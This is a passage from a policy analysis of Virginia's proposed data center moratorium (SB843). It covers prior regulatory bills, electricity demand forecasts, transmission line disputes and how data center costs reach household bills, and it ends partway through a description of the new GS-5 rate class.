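A federal ruling against the ban on interconnection would probably leave most of SB843 standing, since Virginia law generally treats the parts of a statute as severable. A finished building could then connect to the grid. Projects without a rezoning or a site plan would still have to wait until 2030, because the ruling would not give them permission to build.

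## Why Perry moved from regulation to a moratorium

In January 2025, Russet Perry said she wanted to regulate data center development in Virginia, not stop it. By October 2026, she wanted to stop new approvals for three years. In between, the General Assembly rejected, weakened or postponed most of the bills she and her allies had offered.

### Perry and her district

Perry, a former prosecutor and CIA officer, won her Senate seat in 2023. News reports often introduce her as the senator for Data Center Alley, as Thompson did. *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia’s data center growth*, an article on Democratic delegate Rip Sullivan's website, describes her district as home to the world's largest concentration of data centers.

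Those descriptions are imprecise, because Perry's 31st District covers western Loudoun and part of Fauquier County. Much of the dense data center cluster in eastern Loudoun is in the neighboring 32nd District, represented by Senator Kannan Srinivasan, also a Democrat. Many of Perry's constituents live in towns and on farmland outside the cluster, which may be why she emphasizes power lines so much when arguing for SB843.

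In the statement quoted by Potomac Local News, Perry said that the industry has grown for years "unchecked and without guardrails," that families' electric bills are rising, and that transmission lines threaten homes, schools, churches and farms. Perry also complained that Virginia keeps approving data centers although it can't manage the ones it has.

Perry's claims about power lines and electricity bills can be checked against evidence about the grid and rates. Her claim that the industry has grown unchecked is partly about the legislature, so it can be checked against the record of the 2025 and 2026 sessions. Taken literally, that claim goes too far, because several agencies regulate parts of a data center project, though none decides whether the state can power another data center.

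### The 2025 package

In 2024 legislators put off every data center bill until JLARC finished its study. The study came out that December, about a month before the next session. "Now that we have it, we have a duty to act," Perry told reporters, according to Bisnow's *Virginia Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Push To Stem Data Center Growth*.

Perry and Roem presented a package of bills with five delegates, one of them a Republican, as Cardinal News (2025) reported. They called its four aims "pillars", and Prince William Conservation Alliance's *Four Pillars of Responsible Data Center Growth* sets out what each would have required:

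- To protect other customers from the industry's costs, Perry's SB960 would have made the SCC determine whether they were unreasonably subsidizing data centers, and write rules to "eliminate or minimize" any subsidy. Until the SCC had safeguards in place, the bill would have shielded those customers from undue charges for infrastructure driven mainly by data centers.
- To make the industry more transparent, HB2035 would have required facilities above 30 MW to report their energy use, water use and emissions to DEQ, which would publish the figures. HB1601 would have required a site assessment for facilities above 100 MW.
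- To manage resources, HB2027 would have required SCC approval for any facility above 25 MW, after a review of its effects on the grid, costs and the environment.
- To encourage efficiency, two bills would have tied the sales tax exemption to cleaner power. Senator Creigh Deeds's version asked operators to commit to carbon-free or renewable sources for 90 percent of their electricity by 2028.

Only HB2027 would have let the state turn a data center away. The other bills would have changed what developers paid or disclosed.

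Cardinal News reported soon after the session that four of about 20 data center bills had survived. They were HB1601, a site assessment bill, and its identical Senate companion, a bill on demand response (paying or requiring large customers to use less power when the grid is strained), and HB2084, a House bill on electricity rates. The count depends on what qualifies as a data center bill, and Cardinal News' *new governor could see new versions of old bills seeking to regulate* (2026) puts it at seven of about two dozen. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who thought localities should make these decisions, then vetoed the site assessment measure and the demand response bill, which the legislature had already reduced from a requirement to a study.

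SB960 died because Perry abandoned it. A conference committee had rewritten SB960 and HB2084 into identical bills that no longer contained the words "data center." Perry told Cardinal News that the final HB2084 "did not direct the SCC to do anything it can't already do," and that she would not put her name to such a bill. HB2084 went ahead. According to McGuireWoods' *2025 Data Center Policy Report* (2025), it required the SCC to decide, in a case filed by July 1, 2027, whether Dominion and Appalachian Power, the main utility in southwestern Virginia, sorted their customers into reasonable classes.

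Perry's reading of HB2084 was correct, but in November 2025 the SCC used its existing authority to create the separate rate class for Dominion's largest customers. That class did not settle how much of the grid's cost those customers should pay, which was the question in SB960. Still, the industry's rates changed even though a bill had failed in Richmond.

### SB339 and the cost of transmission

The 2026 session looked more promising. Democrats held both chambers, and the new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, had promised in her inaugural speech to make high energy users "pay their fair share." Legislators introduced more than 60 data center bills, but about half had stalled or been moved to the next year by early March, according to Seltzer's *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly*.

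Perry's main bill was SB339, a second attempt at the question in SB960. The version she introduced targeted data centers by name, but the Senate widened it to cover any commercial or industrial customer of Dominion or Appalachian Power that contracts for 25 MW or more (Virginia General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 339*, 2026).

The SCC would have had until January 1, 2027 to determine whether other customers were unreasonably subsidizing the transmission costs of these large users. As far as possible, it would have had to keep the cost of any line built "solely or primarily" for large users off everyone else's bills. Because disputes over whom a line is for are hard to settle, the SCC would have presumed that a project was for a large user if it served one and PJM classed it as "supplemental". Supplemental projects are those that the utility plans and PJM's reliability rules do not require.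 Anyone who disagreed would have needed clear and convincing evidence.

The presumption would not have covered the big regional lines that PJM requires. The SCC would have had to decide case by case whether data centers were the primary reason for those lines.

A second review, due by January 1, 2028, would have examined the costs of Dominion's power plants and distribution lines. Dominion would have had to propose at least three ways of dividing those costs, including one that charges more to customers who use power around the clock. The Senate's text left the choice to the SCC. *Data Center Reform is at the Finish Line* (2026), a press release from the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigned for the bill, overstates the requirement by claiming that Dominion would have had to use the method that charges those customers more.

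The Senate passed SB339 40 to 0 on February 17, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page *VA SB339 2027* (2026). On March 5 the House Labor and Commerce Committee postponed it to the 2027 session by voice vote. The bill is still pending, although Virginia Conservation Network lists it among the year's defeated bills. Legislators could therefore take up SB339 and SB843 in the same session, but they would have to change at least the first deadline, which falls before the session opens.

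### SB619, HB155 and the power to refuse

SB619 and HB155 revived HB2027's proposal that new facilities above a certain size need a certificate from the SCC to operate. Srinivasan introduced the Senate bill, with Perry among its original patrons, and Delegate Josh Thomas of Prince William County introduced the House bill.

Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 619* (2026) would have required the SCC to find, before granting a data center a certificate, that the facility would not materially raise other customers' rates, make their service less reliable, or keep the utility from meeting energy and environmental laws. The facility would also have had to fit the state's clean energy policy and the public interest. A developer could have met some of these requirements more easily by contracting for batteries or carbon-free power, or by planning to cut its demand. The SCC would also have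 weighed the combined effect of several facilities in one area, which a county reviewing a single application has little ability to do.

Both bills started with a threshold of 25 MW. The Senate raised it to 90 MW in SB619, which was a large concession. In January, the Piedmont Environmental Council had told supporters in *HB155/SB619 Could Create Real Data Center Reform* (2026) that most new data center proposals need between 60 and 90 MW. Those proposals would have fallen below the new threshold unless the SCC used its discretion to treat several buildings as one facility.

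Heckt (2026) reported in *General Assembly nixes bills that required data centers to get SCC certificate* that the industry and Dominion both opposed HB155 at a House hearing in February. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, argued that another permit would delay projects and create "tremendous regulatory uncertainty." Dominion's representative objected that the bill would involve the SCC in local siting decisions, and said the commission could already regulate the queue of large customers waiting for power. The sponsors replied that counties would keep their zoning review. That was true, but Dominion's objection had some force, because a county's approval would have been worth little to a developer if the SCC then refused a certificate.

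HB155 died in a House subcommittee. SB619 passed the Senate 23 to 16, but a House subcommittee shelved it 9 to 0 on March 3, according to LegiScan's *VA SB619* (2026). The House committee agreed to ask the SCC by letter how such a review could work. Thomas and Srinivasan hoped to bring their bills back once they had an answer.

Opposition to state review came from both parties. In January, Scott Surovell, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, predicted that HB155 would not get out of the House and doubted that a permit for particular kinds of customers was the right solution, according to VPM News' *Virginia lawmakers have proposed a bevy of data center reform bills* (2026).

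### Had regulation failed?

Spanberger signed several data center bills in 2026. The table shows the main ones alongside those that stalled, based on lists from the Virginia Conservation Network and the Virginia Governor's Office.

| Bills | What they would do | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HB153, SB94 | Require a noise study and utility disclosures before a locality rezones land or grants a special permit for a facility of 100 MW or more | Law |
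| HB284, SB371 | Make the SCC set up programs for data centers to reduce or shift their power use | Law |
| HB507 | Require cleaner backup generators at future data centers | Law |
| HB892 | Require an investigation of utilities' demand forecasts, to avoid building too much | Law |
| HB1191, SB377 | Let large users invest in new energy infrastructure, with protection for other ratepayers | Law |
| SB339 | Keep large users' transmission costs off other customers' bills | Postponed to 2027 |
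| HB155, SB619 | Require an SCC certificate for very large power users | Defeated |
| HB897, SB465 | Tie the sales tax exemption to efficiency and clean energy | Defeated |

The site assessment law (HB153 and SB94) is the best evidence against Perry's view that the state has done nothing. In 2026 the House approved the final version 93 to 2 (PRIA, 2026) and the Senate approved it 29 to 10 (VPAP, *HB153*, 2026), a year after Youngkin vetoed a similar measure. The law requires a noise study covering homes and schools within 500 feet, and the locality may also ask about water, farms, parks, historic sites and forests.

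But the law only gives officials information, so a county can still approve a data center when a noise study finds serious problems. The Senate had passed a stronger version, Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 94* (2026), which would have kept most of these facilities on industrial land. PRIA's summary of the enacted law mentions no such limit and describes local zoning power as unchanged. According to the Royal Examiner, Roem called the law a first step toward stronger rules on where data centers can go.

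The demand flexibility law is a clearer advance. In 2025 the legislature could agree only to study the idea, and Youngkin vetoed even that. A year later, the law required the SCC to set up programs.

Perry's argument is strongest when it is about specific powers. In two successive sessions, legislators passed bills on information, equipment and energy management, but would not give the SCC the power to refuse a data center. They also declined to order it to shift transmission costs. If the problem is the number of data centers, the laws that passed do little about it.

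It is harder to argue that regulation has been tried and failed. Most of the new laws had probably been in force for little more than three months when Perry released SB843. The House had never held a floor vote on SB339, which every voting senator had supported, and the committee's letter to the SCC had kept the idea behind SB619 under consideration. Strong regulation had only failed to get through one House committee, which explains Perry's frustration but not why the same committee would prefer a moratorium.

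Perry may have moved to a moratorium as a bargaining tactic. SB339's review of transmission costs looks moderate next to a three-year ban, so the industry might accept it to avoid SB843. However, nothing in Perry's reported statement suggests such a plan.

### What a pause would add

A moratorium would stop approvals immediately, without requiring proof that a particular data center would raise rates or overload the grid. SB619 would have sent each large project through a hearing, and many would presumably have passed. SB843 would also stop by-right projects and, apparently, ones too small to have needed a certificate. During the moratorium, counties could not create new vested rights that might limit later rules.

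SB619's certificate requirement would have gone further than the moratorium in some ways. It applied to any facility above the threshold that was not operating by January 1, 2027, even if the facility had all its zoning approvals and was half built. A similar project could avoid the SB843 moratorium if it needed no more approvals. SB619 also expressly overrode the utility's duty to serve, which SB843, as reported, does not. The certificate requirement had no end date.

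A pause would also not resolve every complaint in Perry's statement. It would not change how utilities divide the cost of lines they have already built, though SB339 might. It would do almost nothing to manage existing data centers, while the new demand flexibility programs could at least reduce their power use when the grid is strained.

Some advocates of regulation also wanted a pause. In January 2026 the Piedmont Environmental Council urged its supporters to back HB155 and SB619 and asked Virginia to pause all approvals "until meaningful reform legislation is passed." SB843's moratorium would instead end on a fixed date.

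## Power demand and transmission lines

Virginia's demand for electricity was essentially flat from 2006 to 2020 because efficiency improvements offset population growth. Data centers then caused demand to rise. In December 2024, JLARC published an independent forecast that the state's demand would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers.

SB843 would take effect in July 2027, years after developers began asking for much of the forecast power. Its effect on the grid depends on how much of the forecast growth would happen without the moratorium, and how much comes from projects already too far along for it to stop.

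### What JLARC projected

The forecast describes "unconstrained" demand, meaning the power customers would use if utilities could connect everyone who asked. It does not predict that Virginia will supply that much. The forecast doubling is for the whole state's demand, but E&E News' *Virginia officials warn of grid troubles from data centers* applies it only to the 5,050 MW that data centers use, which would be a far smaller increase.

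Virginia would need a new gas plant every year and a half to meet unconstrained demand, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press. It would also have to add solar power at twice the 2024 rate, build more offshore wind than the sites secured so far could hold, and use nuclear technology that is not yet available. JLARC concluded that building all this would be "very difficult."

JLARC also examined a scenario in which Virginia met only half of that demand. The state would still need new solar and gas plants, and many new transmission lines, especially in and around Northern Virginia.

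### Capacity and demand

Public figures for data center growth in Virginia range from 4 GW to 70 GW, largely because they measure different things. Contracted capacity is the most power a data center may draw. Demand is the power it actually draws, which is usually much lower, partly because operators fill their buildings gradually.

Dominion's data center customers reached a combined peak of 4 GW in 2025, according to a letter to PJM from Blackwell (2026), who directs the utility's data center practice. That was about two-fifths of the 9.8 GW their service contracts allowed as of July 2025. In a May report on its forecast accuracy, PJM (2026) gave a higher peak of 5.563 GW for large users in its Dominion zone, which also includes electric cooperatives.

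The figures for future projects are much larger. Dominion had 54.9 GW of data center capacity "in various stages of contracting" in October 2026, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*. Just over 12 GW of that was under electric service agreements, which customers must sign before Dominion will supply power. Requests are larger still. JoJack (2026), in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*, compared them with the utility's record peak of 24,678 MW, set during a cold spell in January 2025.

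| Amount | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | Peak demand of Dominion's own data center customers | 2025 |
| 5.6 GW | Peak demand of large users in PJM's Dominion zone | July 2025 |
| Over 12 GW | Capacity under Dominion's electric service agreements | October 2026 |
| 16.6 GW | Dominion's forecast of data center demand | 2046 |
| 54.9 GW | Capacity at all stages of contracting with Dominion | October 2026 |
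| 70 GW | Capacity that data centers have requested from Dominion | February 2026 |

### How Dominion makes its forecast

Dominion starts its forecast with meter readings, which it has collected from data centers since 2013. It models its seven largest or fastest-growing customers separately and puts the remaining 45 or so into an eighth group. For each group, it runs three statistical models and chooses the one that best fits past behavior and known plans. It adds the eight results to get a high estimate, then models the industry as a whole to get a low estimate. It sends PJM the average of the two.

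Dominion's formal forecast is for 16.6 GW of data center demand by 2046, about four times the 2025 peak, which means average growth of 7 percent a year. Demand grew by 20 percent a year over the past decade, and Dominion has projected similar expansion "well into the future," according to Utility Dive. Growth of 20 percent a year until 2046 would take demand past 180 GW, far above the formal forecast.

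Dominion checks the forecast against three kinds of contract, which a customer signs in turn:

- Under an engineering letter, the customer pays a $250,000 deposit and Dominion spends nine to 12 months working out the equipment, cost and likely connection date. The customer must already control the site, but has no obligation to go ahead.
- Under a construction letter, Dominion reserves capacity and begins work. A customer who cancels before the power is on must reimburse what Dominion has spent.
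- The electric service agreement sets the contracted capacity and the terms of service. The customer signs it once the equipment is ready.

In July 2025 these contracts totaled 47 GW. Of that, 30.1 GW was only at the engineering stage, 7.1 GW had construction letters, and 9.8 GW had service agreements.

Blackwell argued that the 16.9 GW in the two later stages supports the company's forecast through 2045, but this compares contracted capacity with demand. If customers continued to use two-fifths of their contracted capacity, demand from those contracts would be only about 7 GW. Demand would reach the forecast only if customers used nearly all of that capacity or many of the engineering-stage projects also went ahead.

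### Duplicate requests and PJM's forecast

A developer planning one data center can request power at several possible sites and from several utilities. A $250,000 deposit does little to discourage this when a large data center can cost billions of dollars. If each utility counts the request, a regional forecast can include the same project several times.

PJM forecasts demand for the whole region, using data center estimates from the utilities. It removes existing data centers from the historical record, forecasts all other demand, and adds total data center demand to the result, according to a February presentation by PJM (2026). This method keeps PJM from counting growth twice, in the historical trend and in the utilities' estimates, but the method does not catch duplicate requests.

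In the early years of its demand forecast, PJM now counts only "firm" projects, which have a service or construction commitment. It includes less certain projects in later years but discounts them. Only firm projects can affect the auctions in which PJM secures power plant capacity for future years.

In January, PJM (2026) forecast that the region's summer peak would grow by 3.6 percent a year, reaching about 222 GW in 2036. The Dominion zone would have the largest absolute increase through 2030, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*, a reprint of a US Energy Information Administration article.

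In the same forecast, PJM cut the expected peak for 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because of the stricter vetting and lower expectations for electric vehicles and the economy. However, it raised its forecast growth rate for the decade from 3.1 percent, Utility Dive reported. PJM had therefore become more doubtful about how soon the demand would arrive, but still expected the region to need much more power.

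In the Dominion zone, peak demand from large users in July 2025 was 12 percent above PJM's forecast of 4,970 MW, which gives little reason to dismiss the growth as speculation. But this is only one summer, and PJM had made that forecast the same year, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate its forecast for 2035 is.

### Why supply takes longer

A typical data center across Dominion's territory waits four to seven years between requesting a grid connection and getting a meter, the utility's chief executive, Bob Blue, said in late 2025, according to Utility Dive. Developers in Loudoun also faced the three-month halt to new connections in 2022 and the extra delays that Dominion announced in 2024. Construction is much faster, so a developer can finish a data center long before its full power supply is available.

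Planning alone can take years, even for a substation. In December 2023, Dominion presented the need for a new 230-kilovolt substation to serve a data center in Stafford County, and it presented a solution in October 2025, according to its *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026). A longer transmission line also needs a route, land rights and usually an SCC case.

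New power plants have faced a separate delay because PJM must study how each one would affect the grid before the plant can connect. By 2022, PJM had a large backlog of applications, mainly for solar and batteries, and it largely stopped taking up new ones until 2026 while it worked through the backlog. It also began to study projects in groups, giving priority to those that were ready to build. But many projects that finished PJM's studies then stalled over local permits, financing or equipment.

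The region is already short of spare capacity. Even after PJM, the regional grid operator, lowered its 2027 demand forecast by about 4 GW, it expected to be about 2.6 GW below its reserve target.

Dominion set out its response in its latest long-range plan for the SCC, in October 2026. The plan includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than the company's existing gas fleet in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). Heckt's *Dominion proposes largest-ever increase of solar and storage projects* (2026) reported that in December the company also proposed 2,800 MW of solar and storage projects in eight localities, its largest such proposal. Solar panels produce nothing at night and batteries only store power, so those projects could not replace the same amount of gas capacity for customers that use power around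 the clock.

Dominion's utilities in Virginia and South Carolina plan to spend roughly $65 billion through 2030, with 45 percent going to transmission and distribution and 18 percent to new gas plants.

### The Aspen–Golden line

One of Loudoun's main transmission disputes was over the Aspen–Golden line. In 2024 Dominion asked the SCC for permission to build the line, which would run about nine miles from near Leesburg into Data Center Alley as part of a planned 500-kilovolt loop around the cluster. Dominion said it needed the line by 2028 to prevent overloads as data centers used more power.

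Part of the line would run along Route 7 past Lansdowne, a large residential community. Residents objected to tall towers near their homes and worried about views and property values. They and the county wanted Dominion to bury that part of the line. Dominion replied that burying a 500-kilovolt line would cost much more and take too long. Even the overhead project would cost several hundred million dollars. The SCC approved an overhead line in early 2025.

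A moratorium starting in 2027 would have been too late to help Lansdowne, because Dominion was planning for data centers that already existed or were well advanced, and it had a duty to serve them. SB843 would be more useful to residents near lines that planners have not yet proposed. For residents near a line that Dominion would need even with a moratorium, a funded requirement to bury it would help more directly.

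In August 2026 the SCC ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to data centers (DiGangi 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). That may affect bills, but changing who pays would not settle this kind of dispute because it does not change where the towers go.

### How much demand would arrive anyway

The contracts Dominion held in July 2025 give a rough estimate of the demand that would come even with a moratorium. If customers used two-fifths of the 16.9 GW under service and construction contracts, their demand would be about 6.9 GW, or 2.9 GW above the 2025 peak. If they used three-fifths, it would be about 10 GW.

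Those amounts are close to the growth that Dominion's figures imply. If demand rose steadily from 4 GW in 2025 to the company's forecast of 16.6 GW in 2046, it would reach about 7 GW in 2030. If it instead grew by 20 percent a year, as it did over the past decade, it would reach about 10 GW. Customers with firm contracts in mid-2025 could therefore account for nearly all the slower growth to 2030, and for the faster growth if they used more of their contracted capacity.

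The estimate's main weakness is that a project with a power contract may lack other approvals. Some projects with construction letters may still need a site plan or an air permit in July 2027, and SB843 could stop them unless vested rights protected them. But if developers rushed to get approvals before the ban began, the pause would start with a larger pipeline of approved projects.

SB843 would probably affect demand more in the early 2030s, when many projects approved between 2027 and 2030 would otherwise connect. The size of that effect depends on how many projects the state would have approved:

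- Dominion has connected about 1 GW of data center capacity a year for three years, according to S&P Global. At that pace, the moratorium would delay 3 GW of capacity, or about 1.2 GW of demand at current rates of use. This is 5 percent of Dominion's record peak.
- In late 2025 Dominion expected more than 25 GW of capacity to connect through 2031, or roughly 4 GW a year. At that pace, the moratorium would delay about 12 GW of capacity and 5 GW of demand, a fifth of the record peak.

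The lower estimate is probably closer, because the higher one requires Dominion to connect data centers four times as fast as it has been. Both assume every affected project loses the full three years. Some would lose less, because Dominion could probably keep studying requests and building regional lines. Much of the delayed demand could return after July 2030.

### Would planning catch up?

A pause could help planners by limiting new projects while Dominion and PJM finish work already under way. Some speculative projects would probably drop out rather than wait. The state could also use the time to find places where the grid has spare capacity and direct data centers there.

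If Dominion and PJM expect approvals to resume in 2030 with no new limits, they will still plan transmission lines and power plants for the delayed projects. To change that, the state would have to decide during the moratorium how much growth to accept, or at least which projects should get power first.

### Investment, and moving the load elsewhere

The main grid-related objection to a moratorium is that it would make building riskier for utilities. A gas plant or transmission line takes years to build and decades to pay for. If Dominion could not tell whether legislators would extend the ban, it might delay projects that Virginia would need in 2030. The state could then end the pause with less new supply than if there had been no moratorium.

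This risk is greater for power plants and regional lines than for equipment that serves a single data center. Construction letters protect Dominion if a customer cancels, but no single customer promises to pay for a regional line. Still, signed contracts and PJM's shortage of reserves give Dominion reason to keep building. Some caution could also benefit customers, because if many engineering-stage projects never go ahead, building plants for them would leave the state with more generating capacity than it needs.

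Another objection is that developers would build elsewhere in PJM, which is already happening to some extent. The Dominion zone had 68 percent of the large-user demand that PJM tracked in July 2025. PJM expects demand to keep growing there but to grow faster in other zones, reducing Dominion's share to 36 percent by 2030.

A data center that moved from Loudoun to Ohio would not need a substation or a local line in Loudoun, but it would still draw on the same regional power supply. Virginia's utilities buy some of their electricity from PJM's market, so demand in another utility's territory can affect the price and availability of that electricity, as Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024) explained. Moving within PJM would therefore help Virginia residents who object to nearby power lines more than it would ease the shortage of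 power plants. A move to Texas, which has a separate grid, would help with both. Companies that need to be close to Ashburn's network connections would be more likely to wait until 2030.

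## How data center costs reach household electricity bills

Rising household electric bills are one of Perry's main reasons for a pause. The monthly bill for a Dominion household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the usual benchmark, was $149.92 in July 2025, according to the *Final Order* (2025) from the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) in the utility's last rate review. The order let Dominion raise that bill by about $11.24 a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027, somewhat less than the company wanted. Many people told the SCC they suspected the increase was mainly a subsidy for data centers. The SCC replied that Dominion also faced higher costs for materials and labor.

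### What a household pays for

Generation costs cover power plants and their fuel. A utility that serves data centers may need new plants, and all its customers normally help pay for them. Dominion also needs capacity, which is a commitment from plant owners to be available when demand peaks. Its own plants don't provide enough, so it buys the rest through PJM, where data centers in other states can also raise the price.

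Transmission charges pay for high-voltage lines and substations, including many that Dominion builds for data centers. Distribution charges pay for local wires. Large data centers usually connect at high voltage, so they use less of the local system than houses and shops do. Dominion still builds some local equipment for them, and it pays to finance that equipment before the data centers start taking power.

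Distribution made up $341 million of the $566 million base-rate increase for 2026, and generation made up the rest. Dominion collects fuel and transmission costs through separate charges. Some increases are unrelated to data centers. For example, a program to bury local power lines adds $4.88 a month to a typical household's bill, according to Inside Climate News.

### How regulators divide shared costs

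Most of the grid serves everyone, so the SCC has to divide its cost among classes of customers. For power plants, Dominion uses a formula called "average and excess", which is based on each class's average use over the year and how far its peak rises above that average. This formula raises households' share of the cost because they use much more power at some hours than at others, while data centers run steadily.

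*The Load Factor Effect* (Ahern, Alberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that households used 37 percent of the electricity in 2023, and the formula assigned them 51 percent of the costs. GS-4, the class that then included most data centers, used 29 percent of the electricity and received 18 percent of the costs. Dominion instead divides transmission costs by how much power each class uses when the whole system peaks each month.

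A simplified example shows how data centers can either raise or lower household bills. Suppose a grid costs $2 billion a year and serves a peak demand of 20,000 MW, including 8,000 MW from households. If regulators split the cost according to each group's share of peak demand, households pay 40 percent, or $800 million.

Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand, raising the peak to 25,000 MW. Households still need 8,000 MW, so their share falls to 32 percent. If the new lines cost $1 billion a year, households pay 32 percent of the $3 billion total, or $960 million. If the lines cost only $400 million a year, households pay 32 percent of $2.4 billion, or $768 million, which is less than they paid before.

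The break-even cost is $500 million a year, because households' 32 percent share of the $2.5 billion total is still $800 million. That is $100,000 for each new megawatt, the same as the average for the original grid. Households therefore gain if serving data centers costs less per megawatt than that average, and lose if it costs more.

Households also lose if the utility builds for data centers that never open. If it spends the $1 billion a year and only 2,000 MW of new demand arrives, households pay 8/22 of $3 billion, or about $1.09 billion.

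### PJM's capacity auction

The price of capacity can rise for every customer even if the utility builds nothing. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need in a future June-to-May year. Plant owners then offer capacity in an auction, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant in an area receives the same price, generally set by the most expensive offer PJM needs. Extra demand therefore raises the price of all the capacity, including what existing customers were already using.

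PJM quotes the price per megawatt per day. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM set a maximum and minimum price for four auctions, with the agreement of the region's governors and federal regulators. The price reached the maximum in each of the last three auctions.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the price limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 in most of PJM, $444.26 in the Dominion zone | Limits not yet in force |
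| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | About $325 | $554.72 |

The prices for the first two years come from PJM (2025), and the third year's price comes from a later PJM release (2025). OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives the latest price and the estimated prices without price limits.

PJM (2026) reported that the July 2026 auction left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, even at the maximum price. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but Utility Dive reported that the auction drew only about 525 MW of new resources, some of it from upgrades to existing plants.

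Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38 percent, to data centers, Utility Dive reported. Over the last four auctions, the amount attributed to data centers was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent. Bowring said in Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* that data centers do not pay this cost and that it falls on all of PJM's customers. This is a slight overstatement, since data centers are also customers and pay part of the cost.

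The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for projects that had not been built but could be running by June 2027, according to Utility Dive. Customers will pay the higher price even if some of those projects are delayed.

These totals overstate what a Virginia household pays. Power Magazine notes that customers do not pay the full $16.4 billion, because utilities that supply their own capacity or buy it under private contracts are not exposed to the auction price. Dominion supplies much of its own capacity. The price in Dominion's zone also fell from $444.26 to $329.17 between the first two auctions in the table, while prices rose in most of the region. PJM expected the second auction to add 1.5 to 5 percent to some customers' bills and said others might pay less.

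The monitor estimated that data centers' effect on the capacity market accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent, of the wholesale price of power in the first half of 2026, Utility Dive reported. A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay $10.48 a month for this if its utility passed on the full amount. Dominion's customers probably pay less because the company has its own plants. However, the estimate excludes any effect data centers have on the price of electricity itself or on transmission costs.

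### Whether data centers have paid their share

JLARC's 2024 study found that data centers were "currently paying full cost of service", according to a JLARC briefing, meaning that their rates covered the costs regulators assign to them. But it also found that growing demand would probably raise costs for other customers. A typical Dominion household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040 for generation and transmission, before inflation, according to Royal Examiner's *Data Center Bills Dominated This Year’s General Assembly. Here’s What Passed* (2026). That is roughly 9 to 25 percent of the July 2025 bill.

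The two findings are consistent because a customer can pay its full assigned cost and still raise costs for everyone else. In the worked example, data centers pay exactly the share the formula gives them in every case, yet household bills rise when the new lines cost $1 billion.

Locke (2026) reports in *Data center demand surges* that Dominion's long-term plan, filed in October 2026, projects that bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years. That projection covers the whole bill, so data centers would not cause all of the increase.

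The best evidence that data centers have lowered bills is the study by Ahern and colleagues at E3, an energy consulting firm. CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own. The study estimates what Dominion's households would have paid in 2023 if data centers had grown less.

E3 used the average-and-excess formula to divide the $7.6 billion a year that Dominion needed to collect among customer classes, which gave a household rate of 13.4 cents per kWh. PJM's 2018 forecast of 2023 peak demand in the Dominion zone was 1.6 GW lower than its 2023 forecast, and E3 attributed the whole gap to data centers. It then removed that demand, along with the gas plants, solar farms and transmission that Dominion could have avoided building, and divided the remaining cost again.

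E3 estimated that the household rate would have been 13.6 cents per kWh without the data centers, so they saved a household using 1,000 kWh about $2 a month. In E3's middle case, the growth cost Dominion $704 million a year, while the formula assigned $763 million to data centers. The extra $59 million helped pay for the existing system. E3 ran 2,187 scenarios with different assumptions, and in 98 percent of them the actual rate was lower than the rate without data centers.

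The saving would disappear if the growth had cost 8 percent more than E3 estimated. The study also leaves out any effect on PJM's capacity price, and it covers a year before the recent auctions took effect. Its construction costs for gas and solar plants come from 2018 estimates, so the result is of little use for judging a power plant that Dominion orders today.

Another reason for doubt is that E3 calculated what the formula assigns to data centers, which may differ from what they actually paid. In the 2025 rate review, Dominion separated the customers who would move into a new class for very large users, most of them data centers, from the rest of GS-4. In 2024, the very large users provided a return of 6.28 percent on Dominion's investment overall and only 3.01 percent on transmission. Those were the lowest returns of any class except outdoor lighting. The customers left in GS-4 provided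 20.75 percent overall. Data centers may have looked better in older studies because they shared a class with businesses that were paying more.

These returns also depend on the formula, because they use the average and excess method for transmission, while Dominion's actual transmission charges use the 12 monthly peaks. But at a July 2026 hearing, SCC attorney Andrew Major said there was a "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers whichever method the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). His statement was an argument in a case, not a ruling, but it is more recent than JLARC's finding and concerns the cost that is growing fastest around Data Center Alley.

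National evidence is more favorable to the industry. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, found in 2026 that states where electricity use grew tended to have lower retail rates in 2025 than in 2019, according to Ahern and colleagues. This is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, because companies that need a lot of power look for states where it is cheap. A state's average price can also fall without any drop in household rates if large customers, who pay less per kWh, buy a bigger share of the power.

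The evidence therefore suggests that data centers did little to raise household bills in Virginia until about 2023, and may have lowered them slightly. It gives much less reason to expect the same from current growth, because capacity is now short and new power lines are expensive.

### The rate class for very large users

The SCC's November 2025 order created a rate class called GS-5 for Dominion customers that need at least 25 MW at one site and have a load factor of at least 75 percent. Load factor is average power use as a share of peak use, so a high load factor means steady use. The class takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before SB843's pause would begin.

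GS-5 mainly protects other customers against data centers that use less power than they asked for, or that close early:

- New customers sign a 14-year contract, which can include up to four years to build up to full demand.
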